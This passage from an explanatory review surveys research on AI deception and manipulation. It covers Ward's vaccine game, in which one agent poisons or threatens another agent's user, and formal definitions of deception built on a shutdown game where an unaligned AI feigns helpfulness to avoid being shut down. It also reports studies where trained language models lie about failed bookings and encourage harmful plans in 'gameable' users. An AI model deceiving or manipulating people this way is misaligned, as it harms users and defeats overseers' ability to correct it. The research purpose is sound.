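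Ward replied that the post acknowledged both problems, and suggested ways to keep the agent uncertain for longer. The human could be unsure of the reward too, or the designers could model preferences as changing over time or between contexts. Ward agreed with Shah's wariness and wrote, "I'm not sure I endorse the SVP". But Ward defended the type of solution, an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation. Ward had found it hard to think of anything more robust, and expected that in a world with many agents, they would have incentives to manipulate one another.

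In the vaccine game, Shah's objection matters less if people's values are within 1/18 of each other. Suppose T has learned its own human's θ and makes the batch that suits them. M can gain by controlling that batch only if one of the thresholds, 4/9 or 5/9, falls between the two humans' values. In the worst case, θ is just below 5/9 for T's human and just below 11/18 for M's human. T then makes 50 of each type, which is worth 50 to M's human, while 90 of type 1 would be worth almost 55, so M can gain at most 5. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.2, controlling T's batch is worth 54. The largest incentives therefore arise when the prior is false, and M can act on them if it learns that the prior is false.

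The limit of 5 applies to batches of this size. If T ran a factory a hundred times larger than M's, the limit would be 500, more than M's own batch could ever be worth. This illustrates another drawback Ward and colleagues list, that influencing the target may be worth more than observing them, even with the prior.

### What behaviour reveals when someone may have manipulated it

The prior gives M a reason to watch T's human, but watching is useful only if the person's behaviour reflects what they want. The forum post's Theorem 5.6 describes when it doesn't. Let R_T be the target's reward function and m(T) the behaviour an observer sees from the target after manipulation. The theorem makes two assumptions:

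1. The manipulator can make the target behave in any way at all.
2. The manipulator is indifferent about which targets end up with which behaviour, so m(T) stays the same when the target changes.

An observer then learns nothing about what the target wants, R_T. The observer sees m(T), which by the second assumption would have been the same for any other R_T.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If behaviour does not vary with what someone wants, it carries no information about what they want, which restates the conclusion. The first assumption only ensures that a manipulator could bring this about. A manipulator's indifference doesn't quite guarantee the second assumption. If it didn't care how it matched targets to behaviour, it might choose a matching that varied from one target to the next, and an observer who knew the matching could then learn something about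 what the targets want.

Ward makes a related point in a corollary. Without the second assumption, an observer who knows how the manipulator treats different targets can infer something from the result, for instance because some targets are easier to push into some kinds of behaviour. In the vaccine game, the request is uninformative if M threatens everyone, because everyone with θ above 0 then asks for type 1. But if M threatens only people who want type 2, the presence of a threat is as informative as an honest answer.

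Ward adds that manipulation need not actually happen for the information to be lost, as long as the observer doesn't know whether it has. This is true to a degree. Suppose T believes there is a probability q that someone has made its human ask for type 1 regardless of what they want, and that before the request either preference was equally likely. After a request for type 1, the probability that the human really prefers type 1 is

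1 / (1 + q).

At q = 1/2 this is 2/3, so T can still learn something from the request. If every θ was equally likely beforehand, T should follow the request until q exceeds 7/11, or about 64%, and then make 50 of each. An unthreatened person with θ = 0.8 would then get 50 from T's batch, instead of the 72 they would have got if T had trusted their request. People can also cause this kind of doubt by misreporting their preferences to steer what a system learns, which is the problem that *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses.

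Under the shared value prior, M is supposed to leave T's human alone because it can learn from them. This reason is weaker if a third agent might have manipulated that person first, because M can then learn less by watching and gives up less by interfering. In the comments on the post, Ward described this as a social dilemma in which one manipulator is enough to stop every other agent from learning anything from the target.

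Ward was answering a commenter who noticed a separate problem with larger groups. Under the prior, each additional person gives M more evidence about its own human, so eventually M has seen enough people act freely that it can poison the rest without losing much. Ward had not considered this before and accepted the point.

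## Later definitions of deception and tests on trained models

Less than three months after the AAMAS conference, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli published a workshop paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022). It lists manipulating human feedback as one way of deceiving an AI system, citing their AAMAS paper, and supplies the formal definitions that the AAMAS abstract lacked.

### Deception as a failure to signal the truth

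The paper has a signaller S and a target T, and each of its three definitions builds on the one before:

1. **Influence:** as in Ward's forum post, S has an incentive to influence T's decision if the decision would have been different had S played a non-optimal policy. One such policy is now explicitly enough.
2. **Signalling:** S has an incentive to signal a variable V to T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none if T could observe V.
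3. **Deception:** S has an incentive to deceive T about V if it has an incentive to signal V, and T would have acted differently had it observed V.

The paper's main example is a shutdown game between an AI, S, and a human, T. The AI is aligned (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1) with equal probability. It knows which, and chooses whether to help humans (D_S = 1) or not (D_S = −1). The human sees only this choice, and either leaves the AI running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = −1). Their utilities are

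U_S = V·D_S + 10·D_T for the AI, and

U_T = V·D_T for the human.

An honest AI would help only if it were aligned, and the human's best response would be to shut down any AI that didn't help. But against such a human, an unaligned AI gets −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. It therefore helps too, and the human never shuts it down, which is a Nash equilibrium. The human gets 0 on average, compared with 1 if they could see V.

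All three definitions apply to the AI here. If it had played the honest policy, the human would have shut it down half the time, so it has an incentive to influence the human's decision. If the human could see V, they would shut down exactly the unaligned AIs whatever the AI did, so the AI can influence the decision only because the human can't see V. The human would also act differently if they could see V than they do at the equilibrium, so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

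The second definition excludes more than it should. Suppose the AI could also promise the human a payment worth 5 for leaving it running, at a cost to itself of 100. It would never make this promise, but the promise would change the decision of even a human who could see V, so the AI now has an incentive to influence that human too. Under the definition, it therefore no longer has an incentive to signal V or to deceive, although it behaves exactly as before. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that when influence serves two purposes, they can't separate the signalling from the rest without modelling beliefs explicitly.

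The definition covers the version of the vaccine game in which M poisons T's human. Without feedback, T makes 50 of each type. If T could observe θ directly, it would make the batch its human wants, and poisoning the human would change nothing. M therefore has an incentive to deceive T about what T's human wants. The target is T rather than its human, who already knows their own wishes. Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to signal a variable to someone who already observes it. The definition captures M's effect on T's learning, but not the wrong M does to the human by poisoning or threatening them.

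In other ways the definition is very broad. In one of the paper's examples, an AI earns its reward by predicting a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, so the human has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. The AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance, but under the definition it has an incentive to deceive. In another example, an AI trained to prevent nuclear launches can withhold an intelligence report it hasn't read. If an incoming attack is less likely than not, the human won't launch without the report, so the AI withholds it and again has an incentive to deceive under the definition.

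### When deception harms the target

Ward's forum post had made harm part of the definition of manipulation. The July paper instead proves a theorem about harm: if S's decision affects T's utility only by changing T's decision, then T does at least as well when S is truthful as under any other policy. The shutdown game meets this condition, but only because the human's utility excludes any benefit from being helped. If help were worth more than 2 units of utility to the human, deception would leave them better off on average. They would lose the 1 unit they could have gained from knowing V, but would get help every time instead of half the time.

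The vaccine game does not meet the condition either, because the vaccines M makes also count for T's human. Deception still harms T's human, because poisoning lowers that person's reward from 90 to 68 when the two people's values are 0.8 and 0.2.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistance games in which neither the assistant nor the user sees everything. They find three reasons why an assistant that shares its user's goals may still suppress some of the user's observations. Doing so can convey something that only the assistant knows, test what the user prefers, or make a decision easier for a user who makes more mistakes when given more information. The second reason disappears if the user plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly. A rule against all interference with what people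 see would therefore prevent some helpful actions by well-aligned assistants.

### Adding intention and false belief

In 2023, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, joined by Tom Everitt, published another definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. S deceives T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
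2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

The definition relies on beliefs and intentions that can be inferred from behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to some other policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway.

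Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and chooses to defend or retreat. T sees only this choice, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. At the equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. T then falsely believes that a weak S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. S knows it is weak, so all three conditions hold.

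Requiring intention excludes the side effects that made the earlier definitions too broad. The AI that reports the diamond's coordinates would do so regardless of how the human reacted, so this no longer counts as deception. Running the noisy machines that kept T's human awake doesn't count either, because M would have run them anyway. The nuclear case is less clear, because the third condition requires only that the AI not believe the falsehood, and an AI that hasn't read the report may meet it by having no belief either way.

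M's poisoning of T's human still counts as deception. T makes 50 of each type, as it would if it had seen that θ was near one half, so by this definition T believes θ is near one half. If θ is really 0.2, the belief is false, and M poisoned the human to bring about T's choice. The 2023 definition does not require harm to the target. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system.

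### Models that learn to game their own users

These definitions apply to games that someone has already written down, and don't establish whether ordinary training produces such behaviour. The best evidence on that question concerns a model and its own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, to get positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones.

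The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. When users wanted to hear that drug use or violence was fine, it encouraged them. At first every simulated user rewarded such answers. Because this is unrealistic, the team made only some users in the therapy conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main setup, this information described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such descriptions.

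Safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

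Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They did not run tests with real users, which they say would have been costly and ethically difficult. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a milder effect from training a model to earn users' "Love" reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the most aggressive training, as the model picked up phrases like "bye, sending love!"

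A short search for replications found one close follow-up. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments adapted from the earlier study. Half of their users were gameable, so they did not retest the 2% result. They confirmed that models can learn to treat gameable users more harmfully than others. This gap in harmfulness tended to be smaller in larger models for the therapy chatbot (rank correlation −0.84), but larger in larger models for a general chatbot giving advice (+0.81) and for political questions (+0.72).

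The model's role was part of the explanation, since larger models were no longer more harmful once Eshuijs and colleagues told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist. Larger models also seemed better at recognizing from users' writing style that they wanted validation, and at exploiting that desire. Two models without safety training behaved about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, which suggests that safety training, rather than size itself, protected against harmful behavior. All of these models are small by current standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to frontier models.

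This evidence supports one part of Ward's argument, that an agent can learn to influence a person when doing so raises its reward. But the users' ratings were the model's reward, so the model could gain directly by influencing users, whereas M's reward changes only after T's human has changed their behaviour and T has learned from it and then acted. Longer chains may be harder to learn by trial and error. When Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to 10 turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with conversations of one or two turns. A model that could work out the chain by reasoning might not need this kind of training.

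M would also need information about the person. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

### The missing test with two agents

The same short search found no experiment in which one AI agent influences another agent's user and thereby changes what the second agent learns, so the multi-agent prediction appears to be untested.

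In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The models compete for the same audience's approval, but none of them gains by corrupting what a rival learns.

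Other work puts an agent between its user and an outsider with different interests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental, and changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements. Here the outsider influences the agent directly rather than through the user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected agents that must protect one person while talking to another, because most benchmarks assume the agent is trying to help a single user. That assumption also rules out Ward's problem, which needs at least two users.

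### Removing the incentive from M

The shared value prior is meant to make watching worth more, but M can still gain from influencing T's human. Path-specific objectives remove that gain. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed them for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where designers struggle to specify a good outcome and deliberate action can easily do harm. The designer chooses a default action and estimates what the delicate part would have been like under it. Training then scores the agent's actual action as though the delicate part had turned out that way.

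In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and gets 10. If training scores every action as though the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing from pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path.

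In Ward's problem, the designer would treat the behaviour of T's human as the delicate part. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, poisoning T's human raises the reward of M's human from 90 to 122. A path-specific objective would score M as though T's human had still asked for type 2, so M would score 90 with or without the poisoning. This removes M's incentive to control what T's human does, whether or not people have similar values. But M's human would get 32 less reward than with the poisoning, so a designer who cares only about that person has no reason to adopt the objective.

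Under such an objective, M would also have no reason to warn T's human about a fault or teach them something useful. The designer must also estimate how T's human would have behaved if left alone, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that for effects over more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine this. Side effects also remain possible. In their simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

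Shielding is more selective. Sahbane and colleagues start with a policy they know to be honest and replace it only with a better one that passes a check for deception. They compared shielding with path-specific objectives in two small games. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In the second game, S could earn a reward only by influencing T's choice, by either informing or misleading it, so an agent trained with a path-specific objective learned nothing. Shielding again found the best honest policy. A shield on M could in principle stop it from deceiving T while allowing honest influence on T's human. However, the check goes through every possible situation and assumes that T's policy is fixed, whereas T is still learning in Ward's problem.

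### Protecting what T learns

Other remedies change how a system learns from feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers k people who each label data for one system and may misreport their preferences to steer it. It shows that a single strategic person can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. But in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

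The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The fixed voter may disagree with everyone else, and both fixed options may be nearly worthless. To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about the available policies. They then estimate each person's reward function separately and take the median of the estimates, which limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating. The resulting method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow.

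This addresses only the part of Ward's problem that comes from people's own reasons to misreport. T's human has no such reason, because T serves that person alone, and with k = 1 the bound requires no loss. M gives the human a reason by threatening to destroy the vaccines. Strategyproofness covers what people gain from the policy the system learns, not what someone else will do to them if they answer honestly. The median could limit the damage if T learned from many people and M could threaten only a few, but it can't help when T has one user.

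Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, address the damage more directly. They assume that an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the preference data for several agents, with ε below one half, and bound how much any agent could gain by departing from the policies their method learns. The bound grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover the possibilities well, and with the square root of ε if coverage is weaker. Their method would help a system like T however M corrupted the data, but it doesn't reduce M's incentive to try, and it offers no guarantee if M controls everything T's only user says.

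*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers experts who predict the results of a decision-maker's options. An expert rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards whichever option has the easiest result to predict. Hudson proves that zero-sum competition between experts removes this incentive, but the result depends on all the experts advising the same person. In the vaccine game, making the agents' rewards zero-sum would give M a reason to make T's human worse off.
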